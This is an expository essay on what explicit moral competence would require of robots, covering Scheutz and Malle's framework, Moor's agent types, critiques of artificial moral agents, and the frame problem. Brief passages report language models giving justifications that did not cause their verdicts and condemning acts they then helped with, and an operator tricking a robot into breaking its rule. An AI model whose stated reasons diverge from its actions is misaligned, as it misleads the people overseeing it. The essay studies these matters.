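# What explicit moral competence would require of a robot, and the questions robotics must answer alongside moral psychology

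## Explicit moral competence and the nine questions

Roboticists use the term "moral competence" for the capacities a machine would need to act, judge and communicate well with respect to moral norms. It is a subject in machine ethics, which studies how machines could consider ethics in their own decisions, and it draws on robotics, moral psychology and logic. In 2014, Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, began to set out what this competence would consist of. The US Office of Naval Research funded a joint project, led by Scheutz, Malle and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, to study moral competence in people and then build some of it into robots (Brown University, 2014).

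Their recurring example comes from elder care. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, a chapter he circulated in 2014, Scheutz describes a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. The robot prepares food, feeds the patient, makes sure the patient takes required medicine, and alerts a remote health-care supervisor if the patient gets worse. It must consult the supervisor before giving any medication, and it has a general goal of minimizing the patient's pain. One morning, after a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot detects this from the patient's face and offers to help the patient find a more comfortable position in bed, but the patient asks for pain medication instead. According to the robot's information, the medication is appropriate and would have no side effects, but the wireless connection is down and repeated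 attempts to reach the supervisor fail. The robot can either give the medication without permission or withhold it and let the patient suffer needlessly.

The care robot faces two norms of care work, "ask before you medicate" and "relieve pain". A norm is a community's shared expectation that people should or should not do something in a given kind of context. An obligation is what a norm requires, and an action is impermissible if at least one applicable norm forbids it. Giving the drug violates the first norm only if the supervisor has not given permission. A moral dilemma is a situation in which moral requirements conflict, so that meeting one breaks another. Scheutz deliberately uses the term loosely to avoid the philosophical debate over whether genuine dilemmas exist. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), distinguish obligation dilemmas, where an agent ought to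 do each of two things but cannot do both, from prohibition dilemmas, where norms forbid every feasible action. If withholding relief also counts as a forbidden act, the care robot is in a prohibition dilemma. Dilemmas are the hard cases within a much larger class of morally charged situations, in which an agent's action or inaction may harm someone or violate a norm.

Scheutz suggests that a human carer's decision would depend on how severe the pain was, on the carer's empathy and willingness to ignore strict orders, and on whether the carer could justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards. He offers this as a conjecture and cites no study of carers, but it does show that the decision involves much more than a rule about medication.

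### Four kinds of ethical agent

Most of this literature still uses a classification of machines that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) explains it with examples. An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically about safety, built into its design, as when a plane carries a device that warns the pilots that they are close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what it should do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to turn to fiction for an example, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality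 and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example. Moor advised the field to aim at explicit agents because full ones might never exist and to settle for implicit ones was "to be content with too little".

Explicit agents, in Moor's phrase, act "from" ethics and not merely according to it. Suppose the care robot's designers fit it with a medicine drawer that stays locked until the supervisor sends a code. This robot is an implicit ethical agent, and on most days a good one. But on the morning of the failed connection the drawer stays shut, and nothing in the robot represents the patient's pain as a reason to open it. An explicit agent would represent both requirements in a form it could reason with, so it could at least recognize that either course breaks one of them, even if it still decided to leave the drawer shut.

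The line between implicit and explicit agency is less clear than the examples suggest. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may in some cases be "only a matter of degree". Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, works with a robot that simulates the consequences of each possible next action and picks one by fixed harm-minimising rules. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he grants that the robot cannot choose how to behave or justify its decisions, but he still classes it as explicit because it models and evaluates consequences before it acts. Müller's example of explicit agency in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is likewise the use of formal methods to estimate utility.

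Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would not count machines of this sort as explicit ethical agents. They point out that a pocket calculator can be said to maximise the utility of correct arithmetic, yet it is not an ethical reasoner. They likewise class a machine as implicit if it receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and computes the best course of action. They also object to Moor's test, which looks at a machine's internal logic, because the systems are too complex and opaque for anyone to apply it. They propose judging from outside whether a machine is explicit, on two conditions. First, observers must have a theory that partly predicts the machine's behaviour, does so better than any rival theory, and marks out some of the available actions as ethical. Second, it must be impossible for anyone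 to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the manufacturer can prove that the cleaner will never push the toddler down the stairs, the cleaner is implicitly ethical. If, on the best theory of its behaviour, it generally avoids such actions but is not guaranteed to, it can count as explicitly ethical, and people can sensibly ask whether it is to blame when it fails. The formal version uses three sets: the actions *A* open to the machine, the actions *G* among them that meet people's ethical expectations, and the actions *C* that would be evidence of a malfunction. For an explicit agent, (*A* \ *G*) \ *C* must not be empty, which means that the machine can do something wrong without malfunctioning. For an implicit agent, every action it treats as permitted meets expectations,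 and every other action is a malfunction. No machine can be both in the same situation, because an implicit agent can do wrong only by malfunctioning.

The proof is sound, but the definition has an awkward result. A robot that reasoned with norms so reliably that its makers could vouch for its conduct would count as implicit because it reasoned well. Moor's criterion is more useful for working out what a robot must be able to do. Under that criterion, an explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them to decide what to do. The critics have a stronger argument about evidence. Moor thought the most credible test of a machine's competence was to ask it for justifications. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reply that a machine can give fitting reasons that did not cause its actions.

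### The elements of moral competence

People expect more of one another than deciding what to do, and the care robot would also have to explain itself once the connection came back. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), therefore list five elements of moral competence, starting with those the others depend on.

Moral competence rests on a system of norms, which runs from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) through broader principles (be polite to the elderly) to abstract values such as fairness. The context determines which norms are active. The agent also needs a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for violations and the people who commit them, and for responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. Moral cognition and affect is the capacity to detect that an event violates a norm and to judge the person responsible.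 If Sharon takes a t-shirt out of a shop without paying because she is homeless and needs a shirt, most people will call it intentional. If she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, they won't, and a competent judge blames her less. Moral decision and action means letting norms guide and constrain one's own plans. Malle and Scheutz separate this from judgment because people can be better at one than the other. Young children can spot a number of norm violations but often have trouble fitting the same norms into their own actions. Moral communication covers criticising others and accounting for one's own behaviour, by giving reasons that justify an intentional violation or causes that excuse an accidental one.

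Affect is the least settled item. Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, and they think a robot without emotion could make acceptable moral judgments if it were sensitive to the right information. But they expect trouble in conversation, where a robot that coldly announced how much blame a man deserved for hitting a child in the face could upset the person it was talking to.

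The number of elements has varied. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) lists four, because it groups norms with the language for talking about them. The 2015 version makes vocabulary a separate element, bringing the total to five. *Learning How to Behave* (Malle and Scheutz, 2019) keeps the five and sorts them into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication). Two claims that come with the 2015 list matter more than the count. The first is that moral competence differs from moral agency, so engineers can work on it before settling whether a robot has consciousness or free will. The second is that competence can be partial. A security monitor, for example, might recognise violations well but be unable to make moral decisions of its own.

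By that measure, robots had made little progress by the late 2010s. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) wrote that no cognitive architecture (the software framework that connects an agent's perception, reasoning and action) had even rudimentary moral competence. Two years later, he and Malle called the competence of existing robots "at best rudimentary".

Researchers who study language models have since given the term a narrower sense. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The worry is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues had a similar fear about machines that supply reasons on request. More favourably, *Are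 LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that rubrics written by frontier models for analysing moral cases captured 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in human-written rubrics. This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a written case, which is part of moral cognition, but it does not show what a robot running on such a model would do with the medicine.

### The nine questions

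Scheutz ended his chapter with a list of questions for roboticists to take up in parallel with psychologists' work on human moral competence. Springer published the chapter in 2016 in *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller that grew out of a conference in Oxford in September 2013.

The wording reflects how robots chose their actions at the time. Designers wrote scripts, which are sequences of actions leading to a goal, or gave the robot a planner, a program that finds such sequences itself. To choose among alternatives, the robot could use a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and take the action with the highest expected number. Today the planning is often done by a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) dates the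 start of this practice to 2021 and 2022. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a vision-language model. It plans tasks of many steps and, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, leaves the movements to a second model. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) omit the second model and have a general-purpose model call a humanoid robot's skills directly. In one of their demonstrations, a person who has forgotten some medicine asks the robot to get it. The request is similar to the elder-care patient's but comes with no rule about permission.

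Scheutz called his list "a first attempt". Most of its questions fall under one or two of the elements of competence, though he did not make that connection himself.

| Scheutz's question | Element of competence |
|---|---|
| 1. How can a robot detect a morally charged context, or a dilemma? | Moral cognition |
| 2. How can it detect that a set of actions is not permissible? | Moral cognition; decision and action |
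| 3. How should designers define representations for moral reasoning, and how should robots use them? | System of norms; in part, vocabulary |
| 4. How can a robot detect that all its possible actions are impermissible? | Moral cognition; decision and action |
| 5. How can it choose the best of several impermissible actions? | Decision and action |
| 6. How can utility-theoretic calculations incorporate moral values? | Decision and action |
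| 7. How can a robot cope with the computation and knowledge that informed moral decisions demand? | Moral cognition; decision and action |
| 8. How can it arrive at an ethically sound decision within a time limit? | Decision and action |
| 9. How can researchers determine whether humans will accept moral robots? | None directly; communication comes nearest |

The list is mostly about decision and action, as one would expect from someone who builds control software. It barely covers communication, which is odd because Scheutz thought that a carer's choice in the elder-care case might depend on being able to justify it later. It also has no question about blame, or how a robot should judge what other people have done. It has no question about affect either, although he expected empathy to be one of the things that would influence a human carer.

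The most serious omission from the nine questions is how a robot acquires its norms. A designer might write down the two norms that conflict in the elder-care case, but a household has many more. By 2019, Malle and Scheutz had concluded that nobody could program the whole network of human norms in advance, and that robots would need to learn the norms of the places where they work and keep that knowledge up to date.

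## The case for explicit moral reasoning, and for not waiting for psychology

Work on the nine questions is worth the trouble only if robots need to reason about norms in the first place. Scheutz argues for this before he lists the questions, in five steps:

1. Robots will decide for themselves what to do, to varying degrees and often with nobody watching.
2. They will do so in an open world, where objects and events appear that their designers did not foresee. Robots that learn on the job leave their designers with even less control.
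3. Almost any everyday decision can become morally charged, because almost any action, or failure to act, can hurt someone in the wrong circumstances.
4. Built-in precautions work only in the situations the designers had in mind, so implicit ethical agents will do harm in others.
5. Robots therefore need explicit representations of norms and values, and they need to reason with them.

He states his conclusion more strongly at the start of the chapter than at the end. At first, he says that building morally competent robots is "the only way to minimize human harm" short of prohibiting autonomous robots, which he thinks is unrealistic. By the end, he claims only that such competence would mean harm could be "mitigated or at least reduced". The weaker claim is probably true, and critics have mostly attacked the stronger one.

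### From an open world to explicit norms

The first premise is reasonable to accept even though designers choose how much autonomy a robot gets, because human supervision can fail like any other precaution. The care robot's designers gave it a human supervisor, and it was on its own only because the wireless connection failed.

Scheutz supports the second and fourth premises with a few invented but plausible accidents. A cat jumps onto a parked Roomba vacuum cleaner, the machine starts moving, and the cat leaps off in fright and sprains its ankle. A warehouse robot stops abruptly because its obstacle avoidance has detected a nearby worker, who was about to dash past and runs into it. A doll that cries realistically makes its toddler owner cry too. Scheutz adds that none of these machines detects the harm, so none can learn from it.

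The accidents show that harm gets past the precautions, but they are weaker evidence for explicit reasoning. A vacuum cleaner with a norm against hurting animals would still have to notice the cat and predict its fright, and Scheutz sets perception aside in his argument. Once the manufacturer knows about the cat, a weight sensor or a slower start would prevent the accident without any norms. The open world is also a problem for explicit agents, since their designers cannot foresee every norm they will need or every form a violation can take. The advantage of an explicit agent is that a general norm against hurting animals covers the tortoise in the hallway as well as the cat on the lid, whereas the weight sensor covers only the cat.

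Another of his examples supports the conclusion better. A military transport vehicle with wounded people on board gets a call from missing soldiers behind enemy lines, and decides not to risk going back. The difficulty is how to weigh the wounded against the missing, which better sensors would not settle. The care robot faces the same kind of problem. If any task requires explicit reasoning, it is resolving conflicts like these.

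Scheutz also argues that programmers cannot get a robot to decide well by adding one fix after another. Suppose they give it a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which is sometimes wrong too, so they add inaction to the list. But when the list rules out every option, the robot's program doesn't determine what to do. They could have it choose the action with the highest utility, but an action's utility may not reflect how much harm it does, and some moral principles arguably hold regardless of utility. This argument is persuasive for robots that will meet all these situations, but many won't. A vacuum cleaner, for example, could need only the original list of forbidden actions.

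Even if all four premises are true, the strong conclusion follows only if no other measure would reduce the harm as much.

### Safety features, restricted settings and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) attack that missing premise most fully in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about moral questions without a person's input at the time. They object that Scheutz's idea of a morally charged situation requires so little that it covers too many machines. If any potential for harm calls for moral reasoning, industrial robots need it, and if harm includes the misuse of personal data, so does every internet-connected phone, fridge and kettle. In *Making Moral Machines*, a point-by-point reply, Formosa and Ryan concede that some machines that can harm people, such as toasters, only need to be safe.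 They claim that others do need moral reasoning, and that the task is to say which.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's speech and breathing. Lives are at stake, but the operator makes the decisions. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who often disagree. One of them, Fabio Fossa, doubts that designers can simply choose to withhold a moral role. He argues that if a task calls for moral agency when people do it, anyone who automates the task hands over the moral role too. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael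 Anderson, who build ethical decision systems for health care, would keep a human in the loop where the ethics is in dispute.

Fossa's point applies to the care robot, because a nurse needs moral judgment to decide when to give someone a painkiller. A manufacturer could leave that judgment to the supervisor, much as Corti's makers leave it to the operator. But this works only while the robot can reach the supervisor.

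The critics mainly propose treating robots like other dangerous machines. Lawn mowers have guards, elevator doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that machine ethicists who only want to prevent harm should call their robots "safe" rather than "moral", because "moral" suggests that the robot cares about its user. They quote Scheutz's "only way" sentence from the version printed in 2016, without the qualification about prohibition that appears in his 2014 draft. Even with that qualification, the sentence omits the option of allowing robots in some places or for some tasks but not others.

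Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case. The first is harm through inaction, as when a robot designed only to be safe does not pull someone out of a river. The second is a choice between people, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone. The third is a conflict between safety and another value, as when a patient refuses medicine and the robot has to weigh the patient's health against the patient's right to decide. They limit all three to situations where handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

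These cases show that somebody has to make a moral choice, but not that the robot must make it by reasoning. Formosa and Ryan's example of what engineers could probably build already is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They count it as an explicit ethical agent, if a crude one, because it applies a utilitarian principle. By the standard of Dyrkolbotn and colleagues it would be implicit, because the engineers settled the ethics and left the car only the counting. A hospital could likewise write its triage rules in advance. Such rules fail in cases their writers did not foresee, so Formosa and Ryan's reply still depends on the robot working in an open world.

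The other option is to restrict where robots work. *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues' report on a 2016 seminar, describes two traditional ways of keeping automated machines safe. Operators confine them to controlled environments, as with automated trains and factory arms, or designers give them little power over their surroundings, as with floor cleaners. Neither suits a care robot, which has to be physically capable and work beside people. Robbins later developed the idea of restriction, calling it "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot at a sink might hit someone. Driverless cars would need their own zones, with signs they can read in any weather and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people everywhere else exposed to human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous,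 and that a breakdown or a stray animal could still force a choice inside the zone.

Nobody can envelop a bedroom with a patient in it, but a manufacturer can bar a care robot from handling medicine, so that it never has to choose between the two norms. The patient is still in pain, though, and the manufacturer has in effect made a moral decision in advance that every such patient should wait. That decision may be the right one, and it has the advantage that identifiable people made it and can answer for it.

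The argument therefore supports explicit reasoning for a smaller class of robots than Scheutz had in mind. It applies to robots whose tasks bring norms into conflict, in settings too varied for designers to resolve the conflicts beforehand, and where no person is reliably available. This includes home care robots but not robot vacuums. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, proposes something similar, which he calls limited moral freedom. He would let a care robot make ethical decisions only within predetermined situations, to fit care to the patient's values. He would give a surgical robot no such freedom because a change of plan could injure the patient.

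Even if robots reason well, people who hand moral decisions to them may lose practice in making such decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins count this as a reason against the whole project, while Formosa and Ryan take it as a reason for caution, especially in care work. The two sides are closer on research than the tone of their exchange suggests. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, so that academics can study the issues first. Alan Winfield, who builds ethical robots in his laboratory, is sceptical about using them in the real world.

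### Working in parallel with psychologists

Scheutz concedes that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of. He thinks roboticists should not wait to find out, because increasingly autonomous robots will arrive whether or not psychologists and philosophers have agreed, and many of the research questions can be tackled now. In their joint project, Malle and Scheutz plan to keep checking whether the robots they build make suitable social partners and whether people accept them.

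Some of the nine questions hardly depend on psychology at all. Once a robot has a set of norms and a set of possible actions, finding out whether the norms forbid every action is a problem of logic and computation. Building a model can also help the psychologists, because a program has to spell out steps that a verbal theory can leave vague. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, the opening chapter of a handbook, see artificial agents as a chance to state theories of norms and decisions more precisely and test them, first in simulation and then in physical machines. (This is Philip Robbins of the University of Missouri, not the Scott Robbins who wrote with van Wynsberghe.)

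Van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins doubt this benefit because they think ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Their objection applies to robots that run on a philosopher's theory, but much less to the robots Malle and Scheutz want to build, which start from psychological findings. Machine ethics may also reveal things that psychologists were not looking for. The Andersons report that their program MedEthEx extracted a principle of medical ethics from experts' judgments that no one had stated before.

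Engineers who rely on moral psychology risk building on a theory that psychologists later abandon. By Malle and Robbins's account, opinion in the field has swung twice in half a century. Early researchers such as Lawrence Kohlberg saw moral judgment as deliberate and complex. Then Jonathan Haidt, Joshua Greene and others recast it as mainly a matter of emotion and unreasoned intuition. Over the past decade, several researchers have questioned the evidence for that view and produced new evidence for reasoning, some of it suggesting that moral cognition comes before the emotion. The field has clearly changed direction, but Malle's account of where it is heading needs some caution because the case for reasoning draws on his own experiments.

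Researchers who test language models have already run this risk. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, found that those who look beyond crowd-workers' opinions tend to use either Kohlberg's scale of moral development or Moral Foundations Theory. The latter is Haidt's theory that morality rests on several separate concerns, including harm, loyalty, authority and purity. In Malle and Robbins's handbook, Samantha Abrams and Kurt Gray present a rival theory that traces all judgments of wrongness to perceived harm. If Abrams and Gray are right, a test that scores a language model separately on loyalty and purity may not be measuring separate things.

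Other parts of the subject are more settled. Malle and Robbins treat it as common ground that people judge and decide in light of community norms, and that which norms matter depends heavily on context. They also warn that findings about how people judge others do not necessarily apply to how people decide what to do. Judgment often begins when someone detects a norm violation. They first have a quick sense of good or bad, then judge wrongness, while blame takes more information and effort.

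Much remains open in moral psychology, including which emotions count as moral and whether moral norms differ in kind from other social norms. Some popular findings have not held up. Researchers once reported that weakening people's belief in free will changed how they behaved and punished, but a meta-analysis of 145 experiments found few, if any, such effects. The most important gap for robots is in research on dilemmas. Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Guy Kahane conclude in the same handbook that researchers still need to find out how people weigh competing values, and must study more than the standard cases of sacrificing one person to save several.

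Scheutz wants robots to resolve morally charged situations in human-like ways, but psychologists can tell him least about dilemmas, which are the strongest part of his case. *Limitations of Computational Morality* takes the stricter view that nobody can say whether AI could improve people morally until they have settled what moral competence is. Applied to robots, that view would mean waiting. But engineers can lower the risk without waiting if they keep a robot's norms separate from its method of resolving conflicts between them. If psychologists then changed their minds about emotion or about weighing norms, engineers would have to replace only one component.

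### Theories, laws and people as models

Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Moral Robots*, compare human-like competence with two other goals engineers could aim for, implementing an ethical theory from philosophy and implementing legal principles. They object to the first mainly because philosophers have not agreed on which theory is correct. Formosa and Ryan answer that people face the same disagreement and still make decisions, and that every plausible theory condemns killing for fun. They are right, but robots need help with the cases where the theories differ.

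Fisher and colleagues take such a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television transmitter room, with a mashed hand and extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match, and his injury will get no worse if the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end. A robot that added up everyone's enjoyment and suffering would leave Jones there if enough people were watching, which most people would find monstrous. Mathematicians and economists have done most of the formal work for utilitarianism, so it is the easiest moral theory to program, but it departs from common-sense morality in cases like this.

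Law avoids some of the disagreement because it has official texts and courts to interpret them. It works best where detailed rules already govern the activity. For example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin built the rules of war into software for military robots as constraints on what they may do. Law is less useful in a home. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an elderly person asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and no statute is likely to cover whether the robot should fetch it.

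Human-like competence covers the wine as well as the medicine, but it is also hard to specify. Fisher and colleagues observe that no one has completely formalised common-sense morality. Engineers could train a system on examples instead of writing rules, but they would need a large collection of judged cases, and people disagree about the right judgments. They would also lose the ability to prove that the reasoning works as they intended, which symbolic rules allow in principle. Human morality is also an imperfect model. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite experiments in which irrelevant features of a situation strongly influenced what people did.

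A later version of Scheutz's argument partly avoids this last difficulty. In 2017 Scheutz argued that robots in human settings must meet people's normative expectations or risk causing harm. Meeting those expectations is different from copying how people decide. For example, a family can expect their relative's care robot to be patient at four in the morning, when a human carer might not be. The three approaches can also work together. A care robot could treat the law on controlled drugs as fixed, learn the household's customs from its members, and use an ethical theory, if at all, to check the result.

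### Right reasons, and models that talk about norms

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected in 2015 that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, however well it behaves. They compared an autonomous weapon to a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred. Something is wrong with sending him to fight, even if he never breaks a rule.

The objection has some force when the machine's job is to kill. It does little to weaken Scheutz's argument, which is about harm, because a patient gets the same relief from the right drug whatever led the robot to bring it. The Andersons accept that machines lack the qualities needed to bear moral responsibility, and they welcome this because the blame then stays with the people who design and build them. Fisher and colleagues leave the matter open, pointing out that a moral theory covers both how people should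 act and why, and that several answers to "why" can fit the same answer to "how".

Engineers still have a practical interest in why a robot acted as it did, because that determines what it will do next time. A robot that withholds a painkiller because the supervisor has not approved it will hand the drug over once the supervisor approves. If the robot withheld it because of an odd phrase in the patient's request, engineers can't predict what it will do.

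The distinction between moral performance and moral competence, which Haas and colleagues set out in *Nature* in 2026, is about this kind of reliability. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Language models have seen most existing moral test questions, along with the commentary on them, so researchers need new ones. They also need to vary each question, changing some features that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but a competent model's answer should change if the lie protects a surprise party, and it should stay the same whether the day is Monday or Tuesday. The paper also describes a more basic failure, in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open response.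 May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he allows that future ones might be.

Some writers require more for moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between competence and performance to Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge. It argues that if moral competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it. But those requirements come close to Moor's full ethical agent, and a robot could be an explicit ethical agent without meeting them.

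Under Moor's criterion, a trained model that talks about norms is an explicit agent only if those norms enter into its decisions. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data might qualify, because it can adjust its behaviour to new situations. Adjusting is not enough to meet Moor's criterion, however, and a model's stated reasons may have played no part in its decision. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the justification had actually led to the verdict. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so it does not cover later work.

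*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* provides more direct evidence that a model's actions can contradict its moral statements. In its experiments, GPT-5, a model from 2025, consistently condemned morally questionable acts but frequently complied when asked to help carry them out. It refused absolutely in a comparison case where the person stated a malicious purpose, so its judgments did sometimes govern its actions. It failed mainly on acts that people condemn for reasons other than harm. Snoswell and colleagues call the general pattern a "capability overhang", in which models understand far more about morality than their behaviour reflects. They see this as an opportunity because developers could use that understanding to train better conduct.

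Few existing tests measure what a robot would need. *Position* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's answers reflect human values from whether it can identify and correctly apply a moral principle in a particular case, and finds that researchers have concentrated on the first. The care robot needs the second ability. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* would drop the comparison with people and look for structural conditions that any competent agent must meet. It argues that language-model agents do not meet them.

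Roboticists could borrow the method of Haas and colleagues without settling any of this. They could put a language model in charge of the care robot's planning and run the elder-care case many times, changing one detail at a time, such as whether the supervisor has approved the drug in advance, how the patient phrases the request, or what day of the week it is. If the robot's actions change with the approval but not with the phrasing or the day, the norm about permission probably influences the decision, and it is reasonable to call the robot explicit with respect to that norm. If the robot recites the norm but acts the same way in every run, the recital is no evidence of explicit moral reasoning.

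## Noticing that a situation is morally charged

A robot that can reason about norms still needs something to trigger that reasoning. Scheutz's first question is how a robot can detect that it is in a morally charged situation or a dilemma. It has to perceive the relevant facts, see that they matter morally, and recognise when they bring two requirements into conflict. In the elder-care case, the robot perceives a grimace, but it also has to interpret the grimace as suffering that somebody ought to relieve and notice that the rule about permission conflicts with relieving that suffering.

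A robot can manage one of these tasks and fail at the next. The vacuum cleaner that frightened the cat never perceived it, but a machine with better cameras could recognise a cat, estimate its weight and still start the motor. Conflicts can be even harder to spot, because the fact that creates one may not be a moral fact. The patient's pain and the rule about permission create a dilemma when the wireless connection fails and the robot can't reach the supervisor, yet few designers would list signal strength as morally relevant.

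### The frame problem

Early work in machine ethics mostly skipped this stage. Researchers gave a system a well-formed moral problem and studied how it reached an answer. Gordon Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, objected that such systems assumed the answers to questions like whether a soldier is surrendering. Even a perfect ethical reasoner will go wrong if the rest of the robot gives it the wrong facts.

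To isolate the difficulty, Briggs imagines a robot with a single ethical rule, that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. When the operator orders it to knock down a red tower belonging to somebody who is out of the room, the robot refuses. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight, and it knocks the tower down because nobody told it that driving forward would do so. A programmer can easily add that information, but the robot could still break the rule if the red tower were hidden behind another one, or if a neighbouring tower toppled into it. Every new ability, such as throwing things or repainting the towers, adds more ways to break the rule.

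This is a form of the frame problem. AI researchers first used the name for the technical problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. Philosophers widened it to the question of how an agent can tell which consequences of an action are relevant without working through all of them. Briggs illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three successive designs of a robot. The first fails at its task because it misses a basic implication of what it does. The second is too busy drawing irrelevant inferences to finish. The third fails because it is busy listing the inferences it has found irrelevant so that it can ignore them. This saves no work, because it still has to consider each consequence before setting it aside.

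Moral relevance makes the regress worse in two ways. If Scheutz is right that almost any action can become morally charged, designers cannot confine the search to a few dangerous ones. People may also mislead the robot on purpose. Briggs's operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and the robot believes it. A later version trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away. The relevant facts now include what the operator knows and intends. Briggs mentions research by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on how doctors judge whether a patient who asks for painkillers is telling the truth or seeking drugs to feed an addiction. A care robot asked for pain medication faces much the same problem.

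Briggs discusses ways to limit how much checking a robot does, though he does not claim to have a solution. A robot could track how much it trusts its operator and spend less effort looking for tricks from a trusted one. Arkin proposed giving military robots a counter that represents guilt. It goes up when the robot learns that it has acted unethically, and the robot then behaves more conservatively without having to work out what went wrong. This takes little computation, but the counter does not go up if the robot never notices the harm, as when a vacuum cleaner does not notice the cat.

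### How people notice

People face the same regress in principle, but they seldom get stuck in it. In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest identified four components of moral behaviour, which are sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. Moral sensitivity is awareness that a situation raises a moral issue, including awareness of how one's possible actions would affect others. Without it, a person with excellent moral judgment may never use that judgment.

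Some of this sensitivity is very fast. In *Moral Thin-Slicing*, De Freitas and Hafri (2022) found that people could reliably pick out moral transgressions in pictures of social interactions shown for less than a tenth of a second. Across four studies, the researchers traced this ability to viewers separately extracting who acted on whom and how harmful the act was, then combining the two. The journal version of *Moral Thin-Slicing* (2024) adds that these snap judgments agreed surprisingly well with judgments made without a time limit.

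The finding suggests one way to avoid the regress, because an agent that always looks for a few features, such as harm and who caused it, does not need to search through every consequence of every action. But these features cover only harm that a picture can show. A snapshot of the care robot at the bedside would not show that the supervisor has not given permission, and a carer withholding a painkiller would look the same as one standing still. De Freitas and Hafri accept that people sometimes deliberate slowly over whether an event was harmful or who caused it.

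People also register harm when they are busy with something else. *Temporal dynamics of implicit moral evaluation* reports an experiment in which 66 adults looked at scenes of intentional harm, accidental harm and neutral actions, and judged only whether each scene was indoors or outdoors. Their brain activity still differed between harmful and neutral scenes at about 170 and 250 milliseconds. A difference between intentional and accidental harm appeared at about 400 milliseconds, perhaps because judging intentions takes longer. A robot would likewise need to notice harm while doing an unrelated chore.

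A more disputed claim is that people perceive moral content more readily than other content. Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel flashed strings of letters at people, who had to say whether each string was a word. Some of the words were moral (virtue, steal, God) and others were not (virtual, steel, pet). As they reported in *Is That Jesus in Your Toast?* (2014), participants were right about 69 percent of the moral words and 65 percent of the others. They called this the "moral pop-out effect", and it appeared only when the flash was short enough to leave the word ambiguous.

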